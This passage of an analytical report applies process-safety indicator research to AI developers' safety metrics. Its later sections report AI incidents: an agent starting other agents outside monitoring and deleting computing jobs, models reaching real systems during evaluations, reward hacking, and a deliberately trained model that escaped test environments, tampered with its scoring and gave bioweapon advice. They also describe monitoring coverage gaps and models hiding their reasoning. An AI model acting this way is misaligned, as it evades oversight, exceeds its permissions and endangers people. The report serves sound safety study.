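Travers would spend the least effort on programme indicators such as completed audit actions, safety briefings and workplace tours. He would give more attention to controls on high-risk maintenance and changes to the plant, and the most to the controls that directly keep pressure, temperature, level and corrosion within limits. HSE's 2006 guide encouraged companies to shift their emphasis towards leading indicators. Ten years later, Travers worried that the search for them was driving companies to measure obscure things of little value, and he thought good lagging indicators were underrated.

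### Why the argument never ended

Mazri, who works at the French industrial risk institute INERIS, blames the dispute on the categories themselves. A sound classification groups similar things together, separates different things and leaves nothing out. The leading and lagging categories depend only on timing, which people measure from different points. The terms came from economics, where a leading indicator predicts a turning point in a series of figures. In safety, the turning point may be an escape of material, a change in the state of a barrier or a change in the organisation, depending on what one thinks causes accidents.

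Mazri suggests describing an indicator by its formula, the theory of safety behind it and how people use it. This would clear up some confusion, but it would not tell a manager which indicators to choose. Mazri is more helpful on why HSE's pairs are easier to defend than other schemes. Only a step or two separates a missed inspection from a worn hose, so people can debate whether one leads to the other, whereas a long chain of events may separate a missed inspection from an explosion. HSE's approach gains this clarity by leaving out the interactions between controls.

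A culture survey has less of the advantage, because several steps lie between an employee's answers and a failed control. Mazri would reduce the number of steps by using intermediate results as lagging indicators. For example, a company trying to make workers more aware of incidents could track how many they report. That might show whether the campaign worked, but not whether the controls had improved.

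Researchers remain more sceptical of the distinction between leading and lagging indicators than guidance writers are. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues (2016), in *Process safety indicators*, found that secondary literature makes the distinction while primary literature questions it. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, argued that if the two types really differ, they should be logically connected, and that nobody had demonstrated such a connection.

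### The four tiers of the oil and chemical industries

While academics argued over the distinction, industry settled on a four-tier scale of severity, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) published in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, partly in response to the Texas City inquiries. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) uses the same tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

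| Tier | What it holds | Main criteria or examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events of greater consequence | A worker dies or misses days of work through injury; a member of the public dies or goes to hospital; officials order an evacuation or tell residents to shelter; a fire or explosion costs the company at least $100,000; a release reaches the material's Tier 1 threshold within an hour |
| 2 | Events of lesser consequence | A worker has a less serious but recordable injury; a fire or explosion costs between $2,500 and $100,000; a release falls within a lower range of quantities |
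| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Equipment runs outside its safe limits; a relief valve opens or an automatic shutdown starts; a tank or pipe fails an inspection; a release is too small for Tier 2 |
| 4 | Operating discipline and performance of the management system | Management reviews, audits, surveys and observations of people at work |

One consequence is enough to put an event in Tier 1 or 2, but the process must have been directly involved. If a worker falls off a ladder beside a reactor, the injury doesn't count unless a chemical release caused the fall. The release thresholds depend on how dangerous the material is.

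API designed Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting across the industry, so they need standard definitions. CCPS considers Tiers 3 and 4 too specific to each facility for comparisons between companies. It intends them for internal use, although a site may also report them to its local community. CCPS requires nothing, but the 2021 edition of API's standard requires companies to report the severity of their Tier 1 events. An event scores 1, 3, 9 or 27 points for each of five kinds of consequence, up to a total of 135. The death of one employee scores 9, and the death of a member of the public scores 27.

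To compare companies of different sizes, CCPS divides the number of events by the hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hours worked would be a poor measure of exposure at an AI developer, where agents can take thousands of actions while their supervisors are off work. CCPS also excludes research laboratories. AI developers shouldn't copy this rule either, because some of the most dangerous things they do happen in research, before they release a model.

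A change in definitions can also change the number of events counted when nothing at the plant has changed. The 2021 editions moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and releases of moderate ones no longer count in either tier. CCPS acknowledges that companies may report fewer events as a result without releasing any less. Even a fire is hard to define. Hopkins notes that the Baker panel's definition included soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted switch but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

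### What the tiers leave unsettled

CCPS puts lagging indicators at the top of the scale and leading ones at the bottom, but admits that no defined line separates the two in the lower tiers. It also says that Tier 2 events are a leading indicator for Tier 1. In effect, the tiers order events by how close they are to harm, and Hopkins's rule can be applied to that order whether the events are labelled leading or lagging.

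Tier 3 would hold most of the intermediate failures that an AI developer could count, but it mixes different kinds of event. It includes a relief valve that opens correctly, one that fails to open when needed and one that fails on a test bench. Only the last two are faults in the valve itself. If a company adds these events together, a site that starts testing its valves more thoroughly will appear to become more dangerous. The company should count failures in use and test failures separately, dividing the first by the number of times the site needed the valves and the second by the number of tests.

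Safety culture is easier to classify. CCPS recommends that all companies measure it as part of their leading metrics, which belong to Tier 4. But CCPS also says that near-miss reports often increase when a company starts a reporting programme, and considers this a sign that its culture is improving. If so, a better culture could at first coincide with more recorded failures.

The diagram of the tiers is a triangle, which is easy to misread in the same way as Heinrich's. Mazri says that nobody has shown a proportional link between small and serious events in process safety. Bellamy and Sol report that the Energy Institute, a British professional body, examined accidental releases in 2005 and concluded that near misses were not very good at predicting major accidents and that looking at them could even be a distraction. Bellamy and Sol respond that events have to be compared with others of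 the same kind. A small leak from a corroded pipe may be informative about large leaks from corroded pipes but not about explosions in general.

### Leveson's assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015) that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and are not mainly chains of failures. In her method, a company writes down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and sets up checks to reveal when one stops being true. It prioritizes the most vulnerable assumptions instead of estimating how likely each accident is, because people tend to dismiss events they think are improbable.

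At Buncefield, for example, the design of the high-level switch assumed that someone would fit a padlock to hold its lever in place. Checking for the padlock would have revealed the problem before anyone needed the switch. An AI developer's test environment might depend on the assumption that no model can find an unknown flaw in the software that isolates it. A new model that is much better at finding flaws could suddenly make this assumption false, even though nobody has neglected a check and no control has failed yet.

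A count of past failures would miss an assumption becoming false, so Leveson's method fills a gap in HSE's. But it doesn't provide a lagging indicator to pair with a leading one such as a culture score. An assumption may become false only once, and a single event doesn't give a rate to compare with the score. A developer can still use Leveson's method to decide when to stop relying on an old failure count.

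### Choosing a lagging half

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its staff survey predicts how well it protects its model weights. Theft of the weights would be the outcome closest to harm, but the company has probably never had a theft. An unauthorised person might reach the weights without copying them once every few years, which is still too rare to test the survey against. Perhaps 30 times a year, a person or agent receives access that the company's rules forbid. Under Hopkins's rule, the company would stop here and compare the survey results with these cases. The percentage of access reviews completed on time is easier to obtain, but it only measures activity.

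The count of forbidden access also relates clearly to one control, the system for granting and removing permissions. If the count rises, the company knows which control to check, and it can pair the count with a leading indicator for that control. A total of all "security incidents" might be larger, but it would combine lost laptops with exposed model weights, so nobody could tell which control had deteriorated.

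Some of the 30 cases will be trivial. Kjellén and Albrechtsen, in *Process-based safety performance indicators*, treat a high or rising rate of incidents with the potential for severe harm as a warning sign. A developer could similarly keep a separate count of the cases that exposed the weights of its most capable model. Those cases would be closer to the accident it fears, but there might be only three or four a year, too few to show whether a change in culture had made any difference.

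If even the wider count is too small, the company can hire people to try to reach the model weights and record how often they get past a particular safeguard. Unlike with failures in use, the company can collect more test failures by testing more often. But less realistic tests are less informative, and a hired intruder may be less skilled or patient than a real one.

The company must also be able to detect the failures it wants to count. Bellamy and Sol describe an analysis of Dutch chemical incidents from 2008 to 2010 in which more than half involved deviations that staff could not detect because nothing indicated them. If a developer doesn't log who has access to its weights, it will count zero cases of unauthorized access no matter how badly its access controls work.

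## Evidence from refineries, offshore platforms and nuclear plants

Hazardous industries offer two ways to check whether small failures and a poor safety culture warn of major accidents. Investigators can trace a disaster back through the years before it, which covers the accidents that matter most but only one site at a time. Researchers can also survey staff at dozens of sites and compare the answers with each site's record of leaks, shutdowns and other failures, though this links the answers to smaller failures rather than to disasters.

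### Texas City before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes many controls failing at once. Instruments malfunctioned, written procedures did not match what operators did, one shift told the next too little, and operators were tired and poorly trained. Operators had overfilled the tower before.

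BP's managers received several warnings about the Texas City refinery. A 2002 study warned of a major incident there, and a 2003 audit found that its infrastructure and equipment were in poor condition. Process safety performance declined further in 2004. A survey by the consultancy Telos revealed serious problems, and one of the key risks listed for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged BP's response to these reports ineffective.

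The refinery also had plenty of lagging data. Hopkins notes that it had numerous fires and several hundred losses of containment (escapes of material from pipes or vessels) in a single year. If leaks occurred independently, a site that averaged 400 a year would seldom have more than 440 by chance, so managers could have noticed serious deterioration within a year.

BP's managers took comfort from improving injury rates, Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. A trade body made a similar mistake about Tesoro's Anacortes refinery, where a fire and explosion killed seven people in 2010, a few weeks before the refinery was due to receive an industry safety award, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Using Performance Indicators to Drive Improvement* (2012).

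The Baker panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), examined all five of BP's American refineries and was chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. Its methods included interviews, refinery visits, a document review and a staff survey (Rodriguez, 2011). The survey took place in 2006, when everyone who answered it presumably knew about the Texas City explosion. It could show what staff thought was wrong, but not whether a survey in 2004 would have singled out that refinery. Five refineries are also too few to show much about how well survey answers predict explosions.

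### Warnings at plants that did not explode

Hopkins cites research by Turner, who found that warning signs precede virtually every major accident and that the accident would not have happened if the organisation had responded. The unusually cold temperatures at Longford were one such sign. But this kind of research starts with accidents and works backwards. Measuring how well a warning predicts an accident would also require studying plants that had the same warnings but no accident, which accident investigators have no reason to visit.

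Investigation reports from refineries that exploded can't show on their own whether the problems they describe were warning signs, because the reports could be identical whether few or most refineries had those problems. Suppose four of a country's 200 refineries explode, and investigators find ignored audits and frequent leaks at all four. If only 30% of the country's refineries had these problems, the chance of finding them at all four by coincidence would be less than 1%, so they would be a real warning. If 95% had them, all four would have them about 81% of the time even if the problems had nothing to do with explosions.

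The Baker panel gave some reason to think that Texas City's problems were common. At the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Public Hearing* (2012), the Board's chairman quoted the panel as having no illusion that the deficiencies were limited to BP. If the panel was right, many companies needed to correct these deficiencies, but finding them at a refinery would do little to show whether it was more likely than others to explode.

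Investigations are better at explaining how an accident happened than at ranking plants by risk. The Texas City investigations identified particular instruments and procedures that had failed, and a refinery with a similar tower can start counting failures of the same kind. Investigations also show what managers knew and did not act on, which cannot be learned from correlations.

A fairer test of prediction uses data collected before the incident. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, took three Norwegian offshore installations that had come close to a major accident and looked up their earlier scores for safety climate. Safety climate means employees' perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices, and it is what most surveys of safety culture measure. Only one of the three installations scored worse than the industry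 average a year before its incident, so a manager relying on the survey to identify which installations would have a serious incident would have missed the other two. The scores had also changed so little over time that managers might not have acted on them. Kvalheim and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and three incidents are too few to show that climate surveys fail.

### Leaks on Norwegian platforms

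Norway has unusually good data for comparing safety climate surveys with failures. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reviews 25 years of the country's Risk Level project, which gathers data on precursors of major accidents, the state of barriers, and safety climate. Of these precursors, researchers have studied hydrocarbon leaks (escapes of oil or gas) most closely alongside safety climate. Most leaks do not ignite, but many offshore disasters begin with one.

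*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Kjøs Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) compared survey answers from 2,188 employees of an oil and gas company with the number of leaks on 28 of its offshore installations. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. These results are the most direct support for using a survey as a leading indicator and leaks as the lagging one. However, 28 installations is a small sample, and statistically significant relationships in small samples tend to look stronger than they are.

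Studies with more data have been less decisive. Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010) report in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors* that several earlier attempts to find the causes of leaks in the Norwegian data were inconclusive. Their own analysis, the most extensive up to then, found significant correlations between leaks and safety climate. Given the earlier failures, this result may be partly due to chance, although the analysis also used more data.

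Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues later used 49,500 responses from eight surveys between 2001 and 2015 to predict leaks and acute spills. They found only "some support" for safety climate and working conditions as possible predictors. Having more respondents makes each installation's score more precise, but it doesn't add leaks to compare the scores with. Leaks are fairly scarce even nationally. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway counted 18 at the country's onshore petroleum plants in 2021, which was the second-highest number since 2006.

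Climate scores are much better at predicting what employees say about their own behaviour. Kvalheim and Dahl (2017), in *Safety compliance and safety climate*, used four surveys of Norwegian oil and gas workers over seven years and found that climate accounted for about 27% of the variation in compliance with procedures. But workers rated both the climate and their own compliance in the same survey. Those who are happy with the company may rate both favourably, and workers who break rules may not admit it.

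*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three reviews of many studies, in which safety culture correlated more strongly with self-reported safe behaviour than with accidents or injuries. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 for self-reported behaviour and from −0.22 to −0.39 for accidents or injuries, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. An AI developer would probably find a strong correlation if it asked employees in one survey whether the company values safety and whether they follow its security rules. It would learn more by comparing their views of the company with access logs.

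### Incidents at 62 chemical sites

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) surveyed employees of a multinational manufacturer in 2007. It matched 7,728 responses from 62 sites with the company's records of process safety incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. The 12 survey questions covered topics such as maintenance of standards, backlogs and outdated drawings. The incident records covered releases to the environment, fires, explosions and property damage. The company graded these incidents from "learning events" and near misses up to Level 3, the most serious.

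Employees' opinion of routine housekeeping was the best predictor. Sites where employees rated it more highly had fewer Level 2 releases in the following year (a correlation of −0.42) and fewer Level 1 fires and explosions (−0.44). Sites where employees thought that others promptly corrected health and safety problems also had fewer of both (−0.29 and −0.34).

Most of the other correlations were close to zero. Payne and colleagues compared 12 questions with 24 counts of incidents, which gave 288 correlations, and 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 14 at the 5% threshold they used, so the number of significant results is not evidence that climate is related to incidents. The pattern is more encouraging, since all 15 are in the expected direction and 14 involve housekeeping or prompt correction. But a site with many small fires may also have many releases, so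 a single coincidence could produce several significant correlations.

Two of the questions came from the Baker panel's survey, and they correlated very differently with incidents. One was the question about prompt correction. The other asked whether operators had the power to act when a safety device failed, including by shutting down the process. Its correlations with incidents ranged only from −0.06 to 0.13, although it sounds like a more direct test of safety culture. Payne and colleagues suggest that workers at so many sites had this power that the answers did not vary enough to predict incidents. Their figures do not support this explanation, because the answers varied more between sites than the answers about housekeeping did.

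An AI developer may learn something useful by asking its engineers whether they could stop a launch, but it should not assume that the answers predict failures just because the question seems important. Payne and colleagues suspect that an ordinary worker cannot tell whether all the process equipment is in good condition but can see whether the site is tidy. By the same reasoning, engineers may be better at reporting whether colleagues fix known security problems than at judging whether the company's safeguards work.

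The results also varied by type of incident. Only two of the 15 significant correlations involved near misses, and none involved learning events. Payne and colleagues admit that near misses are hard to define, and some sites probably record them more diligently than others. The average site had seven near misses with an environmental impact in the year before the survey, but the standard deviation was 37, so a few sites must have recorded far more than the rest. Those sites may have been larger, more dangerous or more willing to report.

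### Safety culture at American nuclear plants

In the study by Morrow and colleagues, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, or 97% of those operating, answered questions in the summer of 2010 about training, management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and other aspects of culture. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. The table gives the correlations for eight of these measures, with asterisks marking statistically significant results. A negative number means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems.

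| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Inspection findings with a cultural or organisational cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Safety allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
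| Level of oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Accidents that injured staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Unplanned shutdowns are the closest of these measures to the lagging indicator in an HSE pair because, like the automatic shutdowns on the OECD's list, they suggest that an earlier control has failed. The measure also accounts for exposure by dividing the number of shutdowns by the hours the reactor was running.

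A correlation of −0.27 between culture scores and the next year's shutdowns is useful for studying an industry but is a weak basis for judging a single plant. If two plants were picked at random, the one with the better culture score would have fewer shutdowns the following year roughly 59% of the time. With 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.5.

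Some of the other measures overlap with culture itself, so they are less independent of the staff survey than shutdowns are. Inspectors decide whether a finding has an underlying cause such as poor problem-solving or poor human performance, and the NRC uses these categories partly to detect cultural problems. A correlation between these findings and the survey may therefore show that inspectors and employees have similar opinions of a plant. Allegations have a similar drawback, because employees who distrust management may both rate it poorly in the survey and take their concerns to the regulator.

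Morrow and colleagues also tried to predict performance from nine aspects of culture together. These seemed to account for 20% of the variation in the next year's shutdowns, but nine variables can fit a good deal of chance variation among 63 sites. After a standard adjustment for this, the figure is 6% for shutdowns, zero for inspection findings in 2011 and 39% for allegations. The survey was therefore best at predicting allegations, the outcome most likely to reflect the same employees' opinions.

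One aspect of culture, employees' sense of personal responsibility for safety, had little relationship with most measures of performance. Employees rated themselves an average of 6.54 out of 7. Morrow and colleagues point out that people tend to be more favourable about their own attitudes than about their colleagues or employer. A survey at an AI developer should therefore cover what happens around employees rather than how much they care about safety.

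Injuries had no relationship with culture scores in 2010, which would fit the distinction between personal and process safety. But in 2011 the correlation was −0.25, just short of statistical significance and almost as strong as the one for shutdowns. The study therefore does not show that culture matters for process safety but not for injuries.

### Whether failures change the answers

Employees know about many of the failures at their site, so a survey may reflect past failures instead of predicting future ones. Payne and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Brown and Holmes in which employees who had experienced an accident rated management's concern for safety lower than those who had not. At the chemical sites, 10 of the 15 significant correlations were with incidents before the survey and five were with incidents after it, although the correlations were generally similar in size for both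 periods. Kongsvik and colleagues also found that worse climate scores were associated with more leaks in the 12 months before their survey.

The nuclear study's 2010 data do not separate performance before its survey from performance after it. The survey ran from June to August, but the data cover the whole year, so many of the shutdowns could have happened before employees answered.

Looking only at failures after the survey does not solve the problem. Suppose a platform has old pipes that leak every year, and the staff complain about safety in a survey the year before another leak. The climate score would predict the leak, but so would the previous year's count, and improving the climate without replacing the pipes might not reduce the leaks. A better test is whether the survey predicts next year's failures more accurately than this year's failures alone do. The correlations in Payne et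 al. and Morrow et al. do not answer this because they relate culture scores to each year's failures separately.

Other research conflicts on whether safety climate predicts future accidents better than it reflects past ones. A 2006 review by Clarke, cited by Morrow and colleagues, found a correlation between climate and accidents of 0.35 in six studies that followed workers forward in time, compared with 0.22 in 25 that looked back. This suggests that climate is better at predicting accidents. But a later review by Beus and others, cited by Payne and colleagues, found it slightly better at reflecting them. Neal and Griffin followed groups of workers for five years and found that climate influenced motivation, which influenced safe behaviour, which in turn predicted accidents the following year. Climate itself did not predict the accidents, perhaps because it was too many steps removed from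 them.

A survey that mainly reflects past failures can still be useful, because employees may have seen failures that nobody recorded. A gap between their answers and the official count would be a reason to look for unrecorded failures. However, the company should not treat a good score on such a survey as a forecast of future safety.

An AI developer that wanted to separate the two effects could count failures for a year, run the survey, and count failures for another year. There are too few developers to compare with one another. With six companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, and no correlation in the nuclear study comes close. The developer could compare its own teams instead, but some controls do not belong to any one team. If a central security group manages everyone's access to the model weights, its mistakes are weak evidence of the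 culture among the researchers who use the weights.

### From small failures to major accidents

A framework for the NRC set out the two steps in the argument for checking culture against intermediate failures. It proposed that organisational factors predict intermediate outcomes such as compliance and efficiency, which are then linked to safety. The survey studies provide some evidence that culture is related to intermediate failures, but they do not test whether sites with more of these failures go on to have more major accidents.

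Payne and colleagues could not analyse Level 3 incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, because they were too rare. Major accidents are much rarer. Suppose researchers followed 28 platforms for 15 years, and the half with the most leaks had a major fire once every 500 years per platform, twice as often as the other half. The researchers would most likely see no fires, and they would have to wait about 240 years to expect ten.

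Pooling data from many countries would help if they all defined leaks and fires the same way. Until somebody does this on a large enough scale, the lack of a demonstrated correlation is weak evidence against a link. The Energy Institute's finding that near misses were poor predictors is stronger evidence, but only about near misses in general.

The case for counting leaks therefore rests mostly on how fires happen. A leak is a necessary step in any platform fire fuelled by escaped oil or gas, so preventing every leak would prevent every fire of this kind. Poor housekeeping is not a necessary step, even if it predicts fires well. Halving the number of leaks would not necessarily halve the risk, because a company could eliminate hundreds of tiny drips and leave the few large leaks that matter, or its gas detectors could deteriorate while the number of leaks falls.

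AI developers can apply the same reasoning when they choose what to count. An outside thief must gain access to a model's weights before copying them, and an agent in a sealed test environment must get out before it can attack a stranger's computer. Developers therefore have good reason to count unauthorised access and breaches of isolation, even though nobody can yet calculate how much each adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

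## Staff surveys, activity records and tests of controls at AI developers

AI developers already publish some figures that could serve as the leading indicator in a leading and lagging pair. These figures cover how much agent activity the developers monitor, whether reviews finish on time and how often controls fail deliberate tests. The evidence about safety culture is more indirect. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, ranks Anthropic first and credits its relatively strong transparency. The figures are more useful for showing what developers could measure than for comparing developers, because a company that publishes its mistakes can easily look less safe than one that doesn't.

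### Safety culture seen from outside

The European Commission says developers of general-purpose AI can rely on the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this includes periodically informing employees about the whistleblower protection policy and allowing them to challenge decisions internally.

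Tracking whether a company informs employees of its policy measures activity, and a company could email the policy to everyone each year while nobody dared to use it. The company could get closer to measuring culture by counting how many times employees challenge decisions and how often a challenge changes the decision.

Reporting channels could supply similar data. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's page on the policy (2026), the update adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about possible violations. Informal questions may be more common than formal complaints, which would make them easier to track. But, as with near-miss reports, an increase could come from more breaches or more trust. An anonymous survey could help show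 which by asking employees whether they had a concern in the past year and, if so, whether they raised it.

The institute's index comes closest to grading culture in its section on governance and accountability. Three of the section's four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

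These grades are based on public material the institute gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five companies returned. Sixteen of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing, but companies answered them on behalf of their employees. Seven experts then graded each section using their own weights, and the index reports only the average. If a grade changes next year, readers won't easily know whether the company changed or the experts' judgement did.

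The track-record indicator at least compares companies' promises with their conduct. Reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A score based only on policy documents would have missed this. However, a single grade for the whole company cannot be compared with failures in individual teams, whereas staff survey results could be broken down by team.

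What a company gives up for safety is another sign of its culture. The OECD asks whether safety clearly takes priority over operational goals when they conflict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a conflict in the spring of 2026, when the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. This is better evidence than a policy because the company gave up product work, but it is one episode that the company itself describes. The number of such episodes wouldn't be a good indicator, since a company that often stops work may be careful or may have controls that keep failing.

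### How much agent activity is monitored

Anthropic uses AI models to read records of what its internal agents have done and to flag anything worrying. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name from August, quotes how much of the activity these monitors read. The shares differ greatly between types of activity:

| Internal activity | Share that the monitors read |
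|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, for most internal users | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and responses from the most common coding agents, where an action might have a significant effect | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | A further 0.02%, though not consistently |
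| Some uses other than coding | None, though the company logs most of it |

A single percentage for the whole company would hide these differences, and the most common type of traffic would largely determine the figure. The differences matter a great deal for rare behaviour. If sampling is random and an agent takes 100 harmful actions in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 18%. If it takes ten in traffic sampled at 25%, the chance is about 94%. The monitor must also recognise a sampled action as harmful to detect it.

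A monitoring coverage figure is only as reliable as the company's list of running agents. The blog rud.is (2026) describes a case from the August report in which an agent used old instructions to start other agents outside the monitoring. People discovered this only when one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A coverage figure based on known agents would have left the unmonitored agents out of both the numerator and the denominator. To include them in the denominator, the company would need an independent total, such as the number of agent sessions recorded by the computers that run the models.

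The same measure works for misuse filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not cover contractors' exchanges for eleven months, or about 12 million exchanges a month. Comparing the total number of exchanges with the number the filters checked each day would have revealed the gap almost immediately, provided that the total included contractors.

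Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring of internal agents to most of the uses it previously missed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027, which means keeping central records of all critical AI development activities and using AI models to analyse those records for signs of trouble. Progress towards that goal would be a natural activity measure.

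Fast detection matters as well as coverage. Anthropic says that its earlier monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, the earliest of three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during evaluations went undetected for roughly three months. The time between a failure and its discovery could itself be an indicator, but a company can calculate it only for failures it has discovered. Finding a batch of old failures would therefore lengthen the average even as detection improved.

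### Deadlines and required reviews

AI developers' safety policies set deadlines, and it is easy to measure whether developers meet them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several times it had not fully followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

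An indicator of punctuality would record the three-day delay but miss the weak tests, which are potentially more serious because they could make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic considered this risk low. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations, which may have improved their quality. But a company that doubles its deadline can also report better punctuality without working any faster, so it should mark the change on any trend chart.

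The roadmap has a similar problem. One project was to explore how Anthropic's work would function under extreme security, and its first phase was due on 15 May 2026. In early May the company moved the date to 30 September to concentrate on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives 30 September as the completion date. The company says it "broadly achieved" the substance of the project but did not focus on the matching physical security controls.

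The project was on time by the revised date but four and a half months late by the previous one, though the change of priorities may well have been right. Anthropic keeps old versions of its goals online, so outsiders can measure the project against both dates.

Completing a goal can also mean very little by itself. Another of Anthropic's goals was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. The company finished the report three days early and later decided not to set a follow-up goal, although it said a major project on data retention was under way. Any safety benefit depends on that project rather than on finishing the report.

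Evaluations before release also leave a gap, because developers use new models internally first. Anthropic's roadmap required an alignment audit, which looks for harmful tendencies, before the public release of a significantly more capable model. But the responsible executive "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment before the audit is complete. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic does a shorter review before internal use, mostly through discussions among key staff. Anthropic first gave its latest internal model a limited deployment in places with better controls.

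For an agent with access to the company's own code, the more relevant activity measure is therefore how long it works internally before the full audit is finished. The Future of Life Institute makes the related recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

Outside reviews are harder to turn into a useful number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For METR's *Updated Review* (2026), Anthropic provided a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR points out that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence. In a count of completed reviews, this one would carry the same weight as a quick reading of the published text. A better indicator would be how many of the reviewers' criticisms the company has resolved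 after, say, three months, with the reviewers deciding what counts as resolved.

### Faults found by auditing training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts scored tasks in practice environments, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In a faulty environment, a model may score well by cheating instead of completing the task, which is known as reward hacking. The model may then learn to cheat elsewhere.

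By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. In Hopkins's terms the flagged share is a test failure rate, and the number of environments awaiting review would be a corresponding activity measure.

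Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed environments in training for too long. A fall in confirmed faults could therefore mean that reviewers were dismissing more genuine warnings. To find out, the company could have other people recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings and record how many were genuine.

One experiment gives unusually direct evidence that these faults matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where a model had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and give advice on making bioweapons if that satisfied a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models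 misbehaved to the same degree.

The studies of leaks and safety climate could only show correlations. A refinery would not deliberately install faulty valves to test whether they cause an explosion, but AI developers can run this kind of experiment in simulation to find out which intermediate failures lead towards serious harm. Anthropic's experiment does not show how many flawed environments are too many, because it used environments selected for their flaws, whereas normal training mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its real incidents, but has not established this.

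Auditors have also found graders that could see information they should not have seen. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. Developers try to keep the reasoning from affecting training scores, because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its actual reasoning.

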